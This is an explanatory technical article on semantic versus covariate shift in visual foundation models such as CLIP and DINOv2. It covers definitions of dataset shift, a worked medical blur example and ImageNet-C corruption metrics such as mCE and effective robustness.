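# Semantic and covariate shift in visual foundation models, and their effect under natural corruptions

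## What is a visual foundation model, and what does it mean for its data to shift?

A visual foundation model is a neural network that is trained on images at very large scale (pretraining) and then reused for many tasks, such as naming the animal in a photograph or outlining an organ in a scan. The expensive training happens once, usually at a large company, and others build something small on top of the model for their own tasks. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and Meta's DINOv2, from 2023.

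People who build on such a model seldom control which images it will later receive. A camera gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a vehicle appears on the road that doesn't fit the existing list of categories. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift.

### From a photograph to an answer

A computer stores a photograph of a parked car as a grid of colour values, about 150,000 of them if the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels. The model's encoder turns this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. In a vision transformer, the design behind DINOv2 and the best CLIP models, the encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly mixes information between the patches, so that the numbers for a wheel also depend on the door beside it. The largest model trained in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and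 colleagues, 2023) produces an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

An embedding carries information through its position, so pictures with similar content should land close together. Its individual numbers don't have labels such as "has wheels". *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often rescale every embedding to length one, which puts them all on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Two images can then be compared by the angle between their embeddings, usually using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

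An embedding is not yet an answer. For that the system needs a head, a small component that turns the embedding into a class, a segmentation or whatever else the task calls for. The simplest head is a linear probe. It has one set of weights $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and it gives the embedding $z$ the score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. To train it, an engineer runs labelled photographs through the encoder and adjusts the probe's weights and offsets until the correct class usually scores highest. The encoder doesn't change. For ten kinds of vehicle and an embedding of 1,536 numbers, the probe has 15,370 adjustable values, compared with 1.1 billion values in the encoder.

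Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, chose linear probes over retraining the whole network because retraining can hide what the model failed to learn in pretraining. A linear probe is too simple to do that. If it cannot separate cars from vans, the embeddings probably do not separate them in any simple way either.

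CLIP can also classify images without any labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Its two encoders, one for images and one for text, produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs, pulling the embeddings of each true pair together and pushing those of every false pairing apart. After training, the embedding of a car picture lies closer to the embedding of "a photo of a car" than to that of "a photo of a truck".

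Zero-shot classification exploits exactly that. The user writes down the candidate classes as short sentences, the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding $t_k$, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. The probability of class $k$ is then

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z, t_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(z, t_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. They count for a lot. Suppose the noon photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "car" and 0.24 to "truck". At the strongest scaling the CLIP team allowed, a factor of 100, "car" comes out about twenty times as probable as "truck".

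On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Putting each class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over using the bare name, partly because bare names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird.

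Radford and colleagues point out that this zero-shot classifier is itself a linear classifier. It differs from a linear probe in that its weights come from sentences rather than labelled pictures. This difference matters a good deal once the data shift.

### Learning without text

DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. Its training uses two versions of one network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same picture. Each step moves the student's output towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The process also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them.

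Human judgment indirectly influenced the choice of images. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion unique web images and selected those that resembled images in several hand-curated collections, including ImageNet. They combined the selected images with the curated collections to form a set of 142 million.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes visual foundation models as networks that learn general visual features from massive and diverse datasets. This description fits both CLIP and DINOv2. The survey also describes these models as typically learning from millions of image-text pairs, which fits CLIP but is slightly awkward for DINOv2, since DINOv2 has no text encoder. For the same reason, DINOv2 cannot do zero-shot classification by itself and needs a trained head.

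Both models now have successors. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025, and the journal version, *DINOv3* (2026) by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, followed in April 2026. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, Meta pretrained the original 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 using 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, then distilled it into smaller models. In *Introducing DINOv3*, Meta claims that DINOv3 is the first model trained without text or labels to beat text-supervised ones across a broad range of probing tasks.

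CLIP's successors form a less orderly series, because many laboratories train encoders on image-text pairs. Google's SigLIP 2 is a current example. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM 3.

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 encoders to language models that answer questions about pictures. An encoder's linear-probe score correlated only moderately with the quality of the combined system, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59. A good probe result is therefore weaker evidence about an encoder's other uses than about classification with a simple head.

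### The same car at night, and a vehicle with no name

A data distribution is what a collection of data contains and in what proportions. For example, all the pictures a car's front camera will take in a year, each with its correct label, will show cars and buses in certain proportions, mostly in daylight and sometimes in rain. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines a distribution shift as occurring when the data a model receives in testing or use come from a different distribution than its training data.

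Suppose a company trains a linear probe for that camera on daytime photographs, with four labels: car, truck, bus and bicycle. By evening, a car that has been parked there since noon is a dark outline with two bright smears for headlights. This is covariate shift, because the car looks different but its correct label is the same. The next morning, an auto-rickshaw pulls out in front of the camera. The picture is as clear as any in the training set, but it is an example of semantic shift because none of the four labels fits the vehicle.

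The probe may misclassify a vehicle at night, but one of its four classes is still correct. None of them is correct for the auto-rickshaw, and the probe will still give one the highest score. Zero-shot classification has the same limit, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge, because CLIP can choose only among the concepts it is given. This is easier to fix, since someone can add "auto-rickshaw" to the list in a few seconds without new training. Whether the model then recognises one depends on its pretraining.

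Natural corruptions are image degradations that nobody designed to fool the model, such as blur, sensor noise, fog, frost on the lens and heavy JPEG compression. Liu and colleagues contrast them with adversarial perturbations, which an attacker works out pixel by pixel to cause the worst possible error. A blurred car is still a car, so a natural corruption is ordinarily a covariate shift, like the night photograph.

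In one test by Liu and colleagues, an effect like looking through frosted glass still lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. The sentences' embeddings stayed the same, but the corruption moved the images' embeddings, and some ended up closer to the wrong sentence than to the right one.

In the phrase "natural corruption", "natural" means only that the degradation is ordinary and non-adversarial. Benchmarks usually produce these corruptions with software, by adding fog or noise to clean photographs. Radford and colleagues, following an earlier study, therefore class such benchmarks as *synthetic* shifts and keep "natural distribution shift" for newly collected pictures, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes.

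### New to the head, old to the encoder

Data shift is defined relative to some reference data. For a network with a single training set, that set is the reference, but a system built on a foundation model has two: the pretraining data, which shaped the encoder, and the much smaller labelled set used to train the head.

The dark car in the night photograph is new relative to the head's training data, because the company trained the head only on daytime pictures, but it is very likely ordinary relative to CLIP's pretraining data. Radford and colleagues gathered those 400 million pairs by searching for 500,000 different words and phrases, so the pairs probably include streets at night. If the encoder places night-time cars close to daytime cars, the head may handle them without having trained on any. If it places them elsewhere, the head has no basis for its answer, however many night scenes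 the pretraining included.

Familiar classes can also appear in images unlike the training data. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, but Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling it in CLIP's pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, which was worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. They concluded that CLIP's approach relies on the hope that a large enough training set will leave nothing out of distribution, and that MNIST shows how easily this hope fails.

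To isolate the effect of the head, they also kept CLIP's encoder unchanged and replaced the zero-shot head with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. With the new head, average accuracy fell slightly across seven other datasets that show largely the same kinds of object in different pictures. It dropped by 4.7 points on a set of artistic renditions and by 3.8 on ObjectNet, which shares many of ImageNet's classes. It rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely copied the way ImageNet was put together.

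The encoder was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the head. Training on ImageNet gave the probe a second set of reference data, and its gains were mostly on data close to that set. Radford and colleagues said they could not confidently explain why, and the result covers only one family of models. It still shows that "out of distribution" is an incomplete description unless the writer specifies the reference data.

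ImageNet's training images are part of DINOv2's pretraining set, although Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the benchmark's test images. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which reused DINOv3's data, reports that those data also include ImageNet. A clean ImageNet photograph is therefore about as familiar to these encoders as an unseen picture can be, so the benchmark is not the neutral ground for testing robustness that researchers often take it to be.

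### A claim and its footnote

In an August 2025 survey, Gupta and Passerone write that understanding distribution shifts, such as semantic and covariate shift, "can be useful in mitigating the impact of natural corruptions". They add that this is especially relevant in medical imaging, where patients, imaging protocols and equipment all vary.

For the distinction between semantic and covariate shift to be useful in practice, knowing which kind has occurred should lead to a better choice of remedy than knowing only that accuracy has dropped. The case for considering semantic shift under natural corruptions needs particular support, because blur and fog do not create new classes. One possible reason to consider both kinds is that an unusual embedding can come from an unknown object or from a bad picture of a known one. A sensible response to an unknown object is to ask a person what it is,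 while a bad picture may mean the lens needs cleaning.

The only work the survey cites for support is TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). It contains no images. Several tasks are medical, such as predicting sepsis or hospital readmission, but their inputs are records, not scans. TableShift discusses covariate shift, along with label shift (the classes change in frequency) and concept shift (the relation between inputs and answers changes), but states that separating the effects of these shifts is not its focus. Semantic shift of the kind in the rickshaw example cannot arise in these tasks, because the two possible answers are fixed and no new class can appear.

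One of their findings points the other way. The loss of accuracy under shift was correlated with label shift, a change in how frequent the two answers were, yet the methods Gardner and colleagues tested that were designed for label shift did not close the gap. Identifying the kind of shift and having methods made for it was not enough. That should not count for much against the survey's claim, which concerns a different kind of shift and a different kind of data. Tables of incomes and diagnoses cannot be blurred as photographs can, so evidence for or against the claim has to come from studies of images.

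## How do semantic shift and covariate shift differ?

Studies of images can support or undermine the claim only if they use "semantic shift" and "covariate shift" in the same sense, and often they don't. Most definitions use probability notation, in which $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. $P(x)$ describes which images turn up and how often, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct label given the image $x$. Their product is the joint distribution, $P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$.

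$P(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ given image $x$, which a good classifier's output approximates. For a sharp daylight photograph of a car, the probability of "car" is nearly 1. For an image of two headlights in the dark, it might be 0.7, if 30% of the vehicles that produce such an image are trucks.

### The standard definitions

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, set out the definitions common in research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means scoring each input to flag those unlike the reference data. With "tr" for training and "te" for testing, covariate shift is the case where

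$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

Different images turn up, but an image of a given appearance has the same chance of showing a car as before. Semantic shift is the case where the training labels $Y_{tr}$ and the test labels $Y_{te}$ have nothing in common:

$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset.$$

Every test image then belongs to a class that had probability zero in training.

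Covariate shift is defined by probabilities and semantic shift by lists of labels, so they aren't opposites. For a model trained on daytime street images without auto-rickshaws, an auto-rickshaw at night involves both shifts, while a new bus route that triples the number of buses involves neither.

Read literally, the condition for semantic shift excludes ordinary traffic in which a new class, such as auto-rickshaws, appears alongside known classes, such as cars and buses. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this problem by counting only the test labels that are missing from training, whatever else the test data contain.

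The extra buses are an example of label shift. A fourth term, concept shift, means a change in what the right answer is. The four compare as follows in their simplest versions.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from the car's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Cars appear at night |
| Semantic | The set of classes | No fixed requirement | An auto-rickshaw appears |
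| Label | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Buses become more common |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | The company decides that pickups are cars, not trucks |

Label shift can change the best answer for an image even when each kind of vehicle looks exactly as it did before. Suppose a boxy silhouette appears in 20% of truck pictures and 10% of car pictures. If cars and trucks are equally common, a boxy silhouette is a truck two-thirds of the time. If trucks fall to a tenth of the traffic, the same silhouette is a truck only 18% of the time, so a classifier that keeps answering "truck" is usually wrong.

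### Where the terms come from

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which had nothing to do with images. The problem there is that a sample, for example in a survey, can contain a different mix of inputs from the population it should represent. The remedy is to give each observation the weight

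$$w(x) = \frac{P_{te}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)}.$$

If night pictures make up 5% of the training set but 50% of the pictures the camera will take, each night picture gets a weight of 10 and each daytime picture a weight of about 0.53.

Shimodaira showed that with a large sample this weighting is the best choice when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a straight line can't match the whole of a curve, so it matters which part it matches best. If the model is correctly specified, unweighted fitting is best in large samples. Amos Storkey similarly writes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (eds. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama et al., 2009) that covariate shift does no harm if a model has $P(y \mid x)$ right.

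Covariate shift in this original sense is a fairly mild problem. It hurts a model that was only roughly right to begin with, and reweighting the training examples can correct for it. But reweighting fails if the training set contains no night pictures, because the weight then has a zero in its denominator. $P_{tr}(y \mid x)$ is also undefined for an image that could never have occurred in training, so nobody can check that it "stayed the same".

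Image corruptions can easily produce inputs from regions that the training data never reached, where Shimodaira's weights are undefined. Jaziri and colleagues include such inputs in their definition of covariate shift.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some required $P(y \mid x)$ to stay fixed, some didn't mention it, and one required it to change. They proposed the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test joint distributions, and classified its types by the causal direction between inputs and labels.

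One taxonomy of dataset shift separates problems where the inputs determine the label from those where the label determines the inputs. Credit card fraud detection is an example of the first, because a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is an example of the second, because a disease produces the symptoms. In this taxonomy, the term covariate shift applies only where inputs determine the label, and label shift, also called prior probability shift, only where the label determines the inputs. Concept shift can happen in both. When inputs determine the label, it is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ with $P(x)$ fixed. When the label determines the inputs, it is a change in $P(x \mid y)$ with $P(y)$ fixed.

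In a photograph of a car, the car ($y$) produces the image ($x$). Fog changes what cars look like, $P(x \mid y)$, without changing how common they are, $P(y)$. Under the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, fog is therefore a concept shift, although people who work on image corruptions normally call it a covariate shift.

Their unifying paper is also inconsistent in places. Its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, but the list in its conclusion keeps $P(y \mid x)$ fixed instead. The truck silhouettes show that these are different conditions. The paper also illustrates covariate shift with an example in which the best boundary between two classes moves. That can't happen if $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed, because the best answer for each input depends only on $P(y \mid x)$ and the penalty for each kind of error. The same confusion arises when people ask whether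 blur is a covariate shift.

### Other meanings of "semantic"

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives two definitions of semantic shift. In its first experiments, semantic shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays fixed, which is the same as concept shift. This definition fits a company that changes its mind about pickups. It doesn't fit the auto-rickshaw, because a fixed $P(x)$ means the camera captures the same distribution of images as before, and that distribution didn't include auto-rickshaws.

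Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues switch to a definition based on attributes, imagining that a set of attributes generates each image. Semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the category, as the shape of the beak might for a bird. Covariate attributes, $Y_C$, such as the time of day, can vary without changing the category. Semantic shift is a change in $P(Y_S)$, and covariate shift is a change in $P(Y_C)$. In their example, a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day needs one detector to flag a bicycle as unknown and another to flag that night has fallen.

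This definition is much closer to what people usually want from the distinction. It places the two shifts on separate axes, so an auto-rickshaw at night has both. However, it counts a label shift as a semantic shift even when there is no new class, because $P(Y_S)$ changes when buses become more common. It can also miss new combinations of familiar attributes. If the night pictures in training show only cars and those in testing show only buses, the overall shares of cars, buses and night pictures can all stay the same. Neither $P(Y_S)$ nor $P(Y_C)$ then changes, even though the classifier has never seen a bus at night.

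Someone also has to decide which attributes are semantic. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues prefer large datasets with an explicit taxonomy of classes, and they say that no single way of framing distribution shift is best.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin et al., 2024) distinguishes the two shifts without labels or attributes by splitting each image into two layers. A smoothing filter produces the low-frequency layer $x_L$, which contains broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Subtracting $x_L$ from the image leaves the high-frequency layer $x_H$, which contains sharp edges, fine texture and noise. The paper defines semantic shift as a change in $P(x_L)$ while $P(x_H \mid x_L)$ stays about the same. Covariate shift is the reverse, meaning the fine detail changes while the broad shapes stay the same.

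This definition is attractive because software can compute both layers directly. It suits the paper's purpose of catching sensor faults, and it works well for noise, since a noisy picture of a car has the same broad shapes as a clean one but the wrong fine detail. It works less well for fog or a change of contrast, which alter the broad pattern of light and dark. By the formula, a car in fog has undergone something like a semantic shift. Viviers and colleagues want a detector of covariate shift to respond to changes in all frequency bands, "from noise degradations to contrast adjustments", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that holds the low frequencies fixed. The formula also has the opposite problem when fine detail determines the class. If two fabrics differ only in their weave, for example, a new fabric might look like a covariate shift.

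Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, are interested in classes whose meaning changes. They add the written specification of the task, $S$, to the notation, and factor the joint distribution as

$$P(x, y \mid S) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x, S).$$

A "semantic concept shift" happens when someone revises $S$ and the correct label changes for some images, even if the images themselves stay the same. For example, an operator may split "vehicle" into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because a self-driving car should treat them differently, or a factory may revise the tolerance by which it judges a part defective.

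Lamaakal and colleagues prove that if the distribution of images is identical before and after the revision, no test that uses only unlabelled images can tell which rule is in force better than chance. The auto-rickshaw is a different problem, because its picture might be detectable as new. An OOD detector doesn't help with a revised definition, but a copy of the new definition and a few examples labelled under it do.

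*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic" in another sense. It calls pixels, textures, shapes and object parts "semantic concepts" and sorts shifts by which of these they modify, giving background, corruption, texture and style shifts. The object keeps its class in all four groups, so each is a covariate shift by the standard definitions. The scheme is useful for dividing up covariate shift, which otherwise groups a noisy photograph with a cartoon, but it has no category for new classes.

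Yang and colleagues' definitions fit ordinary usage best for the auto-rickshaw and the foggy car. Unlike the frequency definition, they require a settled list of classes, which is hard to provide.

### Is a cat a new class or an unusual animal?

The same image can be a semantic shift or a covariate shift, depending on whether it is judged by the training labels or by what the classifier learned. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles, then shown a cat. "Cat" is not one of the two labels, so judged by the labels this is a semantic shift. But every dog in the training set was also an animal, and no vehicle was, so the classifier may well have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case the label "dog" in effect means "animal", and the cat is a covariate shift because it is an animal that looks a bit different from the training animals.

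If every photograph of a class shows a dog, the class could be "dog" or "animal", so we can't determine from the training data whether a cat is a semantic shift or a covariate shift. Yang and colleagues call the cat a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and compare it to data collection that has over-represented one subgroup of a class, in this case dogs among animals.

Yang and colleagues met this problem when they wanted photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000 that did not also differ in style. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. They removed every candidate class that lay above or below one of the 1,000 in the tree, because its pictures might show a class the model already knows. A picture from "frozen dessert", for example, may show ice cream. To deal with the dog-and-cat problem, they found where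 each pair of the 1,000 classes branches apart and widened each class to the most general category that still kept it separate from the others. In that example, "dog" would become "animal", and cats would no longer count as new.

The WordNet tree alone was not enough to choose the classes. It doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", although cattle are herbivores, so Yang and colleagues removed all organisms from the candidates. Some other classes were far apart in the tree but had similar photographs. For example, nearly all the photographs labelled "aqualung" show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet class. They spent 20 hours looking at photographs to choose the final classes.

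There is probably no single right answer to whether the cat counts as new, because that depends on what the labels are for. If the task is to brake for animals, the cat is a familiar case, and a system that reports an unknown object every time a cat crosses the road is a nuisance. If the task is to find lost dogs, the cat is new, and confidently labeling it "dog" is a mistake.

### What one more sentence changes

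The choice of labels is explicit in CLIP's zero-shot classifier, because someone writes each class as a sentence. The classifier has no labelled training set, so there is no $Y_{tr}$ to compare with. The natural substitute is the list of labels in use.

Suppose a model compares a clear photograph of an auto-rickshaw with the labels "car", "truck", "bus" and "bicycle", and the similarities are 0.22, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. With the similarities scaled by 100, "car" gets a probability of 53%. If "auto-rickshaw" is added to the list with a similarity of 0.26, the new label gets 97% and "car" drops to 2%. By the standard definition, adding the label removes the semantic shift, even though the photograph and its embedding are unchanged.

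Adding the new label would have removed the semantic shift relative to the label list even if the model's answer had stayed wrong. Suppose the pretraining data contained hardly any auto-rickshaws, and the image's similarity to the new label is only 0.21. The new label then gets 16%, and "car" still wins with 45%. The class is now on the label list but is still unfamiliar relative to the pretraining data. A paper that reports "semantic shift" for a zero-shot model needs to specify whether it means shift relative to the labels or to the pretraining data, because adding a label can fix only the former.

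The wording of a text prompt can also affect whether a cat counts as a semantic shift. Replacing "a photo of a dog" with "a photo of an animal" includes cats in the intended concept, but the embeddings of cats may not lie close to that of the new prompt. Lamaakal and colleagues point out that a revised description specifies what a concept should mean without necessarily showing which part of the model's visual decisions has to change.

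### Is blur a pure covariate shift?

Both Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, as an example of covariate shift. Yang and colleagues also describe covariate shift as "label-preserving", and corruptions normally do preserve labels. But the formula also requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, and an invented medical example shows that it can change even when the labels don't.

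In a hypothetical set of 100 lesions, 20 are malignant. Sharp images show calcification (small deposits of calcium) in 18 of the malignant lesions and 4 of the benign ones. Then the scanner develops a blur that hides the calcification in half of each group.

| | Calcification visible | None visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images: malignant / benign | 18 / 4 | 2 / 76 |
| Chance of malignancy | 18/22 = 82% | 2/78 = 2.6% |
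| Blurred images: malignant / benign | 9 / 2 | 11 / 78 |
| Chance of malignancy | 9/11 = 82% | 11/89 = 12.4% |

The blur changes no diagnoses, so 20% of the lesions are still malignant. Visible calcification still indicates the same probability of malignancy. But the absence of visible calcification is now much weaker evidence that a lesion is benign, because the blur has hidden the calcification in nine malignant lesions. If $x$ is what the image shows about calcification, $P(y \mid x)$ has changed.

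Even a classifier that had learned the probabilities perfectly from the sharp images would predict a risk of 2.6% when the true risk is 12.4%. Shimodaira's weights wouldn't help, because they correct for how often each kind of image occurs, and here the risk for one kind of image has changed.

By the causal rules of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, this is a concept shift, because the disease produces the image and $P(x \mid y)$ has changed while $P(y)$ has not. If we work from image to label instead, both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ have changed, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues called impossible to solve.

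For ordinary photographs, the difference is often too small to matter. A slightly blurred car is still clearly a car, so $P(y \mid x)$ is close to 1 before and after the blur. The difference matters when the corruption removes the evidence on which the label depends, which happens at lower severity when that evidence is a few small specks.

One could reasonably object that the example reduces an image to one feature, when a real image would also show that it is blurred. If $x$ includes blur, "blurred, none visible" and "sharp, none visible" are different values of $x$, with risks of 12.4% and 2.6%. Suppose one training image in ten is blurred, and later half of all images are. Neither risk has to change as a result, so this is a covariate shift in the strict sense, and a classifier that has learned both risks can be used unchanged.

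That defence works only if the blur is still detectable in the embedding, since the head doesn't receive the image. Suppose an encoder gives sharp and blurred images without visible calcification the same embedding. The head must then assign both the same risk, but the correct risk for that embedding depends on the proportion of blurred images. It is 3.7% when a tenth of the images are blurred and 7.8% when half are. The same change in the scanner is a covariate shift for the images but not for their embeddings, because the encoder has discarded the information the head needed to assign blurred images a higher risk.

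## How much performance do pretrained encoders lose under natural corruptions?

Researchers usually measure how much corruptions hurt a classifier by counting its mistakes on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to corrupt each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways at five severities, so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label.

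| Group | Corruptions | Everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, time of day |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlarging a small picture, compression |

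The software varies the corruptions where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Some corruptions are barely visible at severity 1, while at severity 5 they can hide most of the object.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation.

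### Turning 75 error rates into one score

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To put the 15 on a comparable scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $S_f(c)$ is the sum of model $f$'s error rates at the five severities of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

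$$CE_f(c) = \frac{S_f(c)}{S_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)}.$$

The following error rates, in percent, are invented.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
| Model A | 15 | 20 | 25 | 33 | 42 | 50 | 170 |
| Model B | 10 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 37 | 45 | 145 |

Model A's corruption error is 170/395, or 43%. Mean corruption error (mCE) averages the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

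Model B's corruption error is 37%. Its error is five points lower than Model A's in every condition, including on clean photographs, so corruption raises both models' error by the same number of points. A model can therefore improve its mCE by becoming a better classifier overall, without becoming more robust to corruption.

The relative corruption error removes this effect by first subtracting each model's clean error, $C_f$, once for each of the five severities:

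$$\text{Relative } CE_f(c) = \frac{S_f(c) - 5\,C_f}{S_{\text{AlexNet}}(c) - 5\,C_{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The relative corruption error is (170 − 75)/(395 − 215), or 53%, for model A and (145 − 50)/(395 − 215), also 53%, for model B. The mean over all corruptions is the relative mCE.

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE, which corrects for clean error, rose to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness. Clean accuracy didn't explain all the differences between networks, though. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a lower mCE, 73.4, and a lower relative mCE, 92.8.

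Relative mCE has its own bias, which favors weak classifiers because their error has less room to rise. AlexNet's error can rise by at most 56.5 percentage points before reaching 100%, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. A classifier that guesses at random has a relative mCE of about zero, since corruption can't make its guesses any worse.

A simpler measure is the retention rate, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Model A averages 66% on corrupted images and 85% on clean ones, so it retains 78%. Model B averages 71% and 90%, so it retains 79%. Retention doesn't require a baseline network, but it doesn't show whether the loss is unusual for a model of that quality.

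Effective robustness addresses that question. Researchers plot clean accuracy against accuracy under shift for many reference models and fit a curve, $\beta$. A new model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

$$ER(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\right).$$

Suppose reference models with 85% clean accuracy typically reach 66% on corrupted images, and those with 90% typically reach 74%. Model A then has an effective robustness of 0, and model B has −3. B is better than A by mCE, equal by relative corruption error, slightly better by retention and worse by effective robustness. Someone choosing a model for a foggy road mostly cares about the errors it will make there, so B is the better choice. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method adds robustness needs a measure that corrects for clean accuracy.

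Small differences in these scores can also come from the test procedure. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so comparing scores within one table is safer than comparing them across papers.

### Scores of newer encoders

Siméoni and colleagues provide such a table. They trained a linear probe on clean ImageNet photographs for each of nine pretrained encoders and tested the probes on ImageNet-C. The third column below, calculated here from the accuracies they reported, is each probe's clean error divided by AlexNet's 43.5%.

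| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean error as % of AlexNet's | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 27 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 25 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 29 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 28 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 28 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 25 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 32 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 28 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 35 | 40.0 |

DINOv3 has an mCE of 19.6, so it makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet on a typical corruption. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 comes from a different paper, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to different pipelines.

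Clean accuracy explains little of the ranking in the table. AM-RADIOv2.5, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP are within 0.1 points of each other on clean photographs, yet their mCEs range from 27.1 to 33.0. SigLIP 2 is 1.8 points more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones. These comparisons roughly account for differences in clean accuracy, which effective robustness does with a fitted curve.

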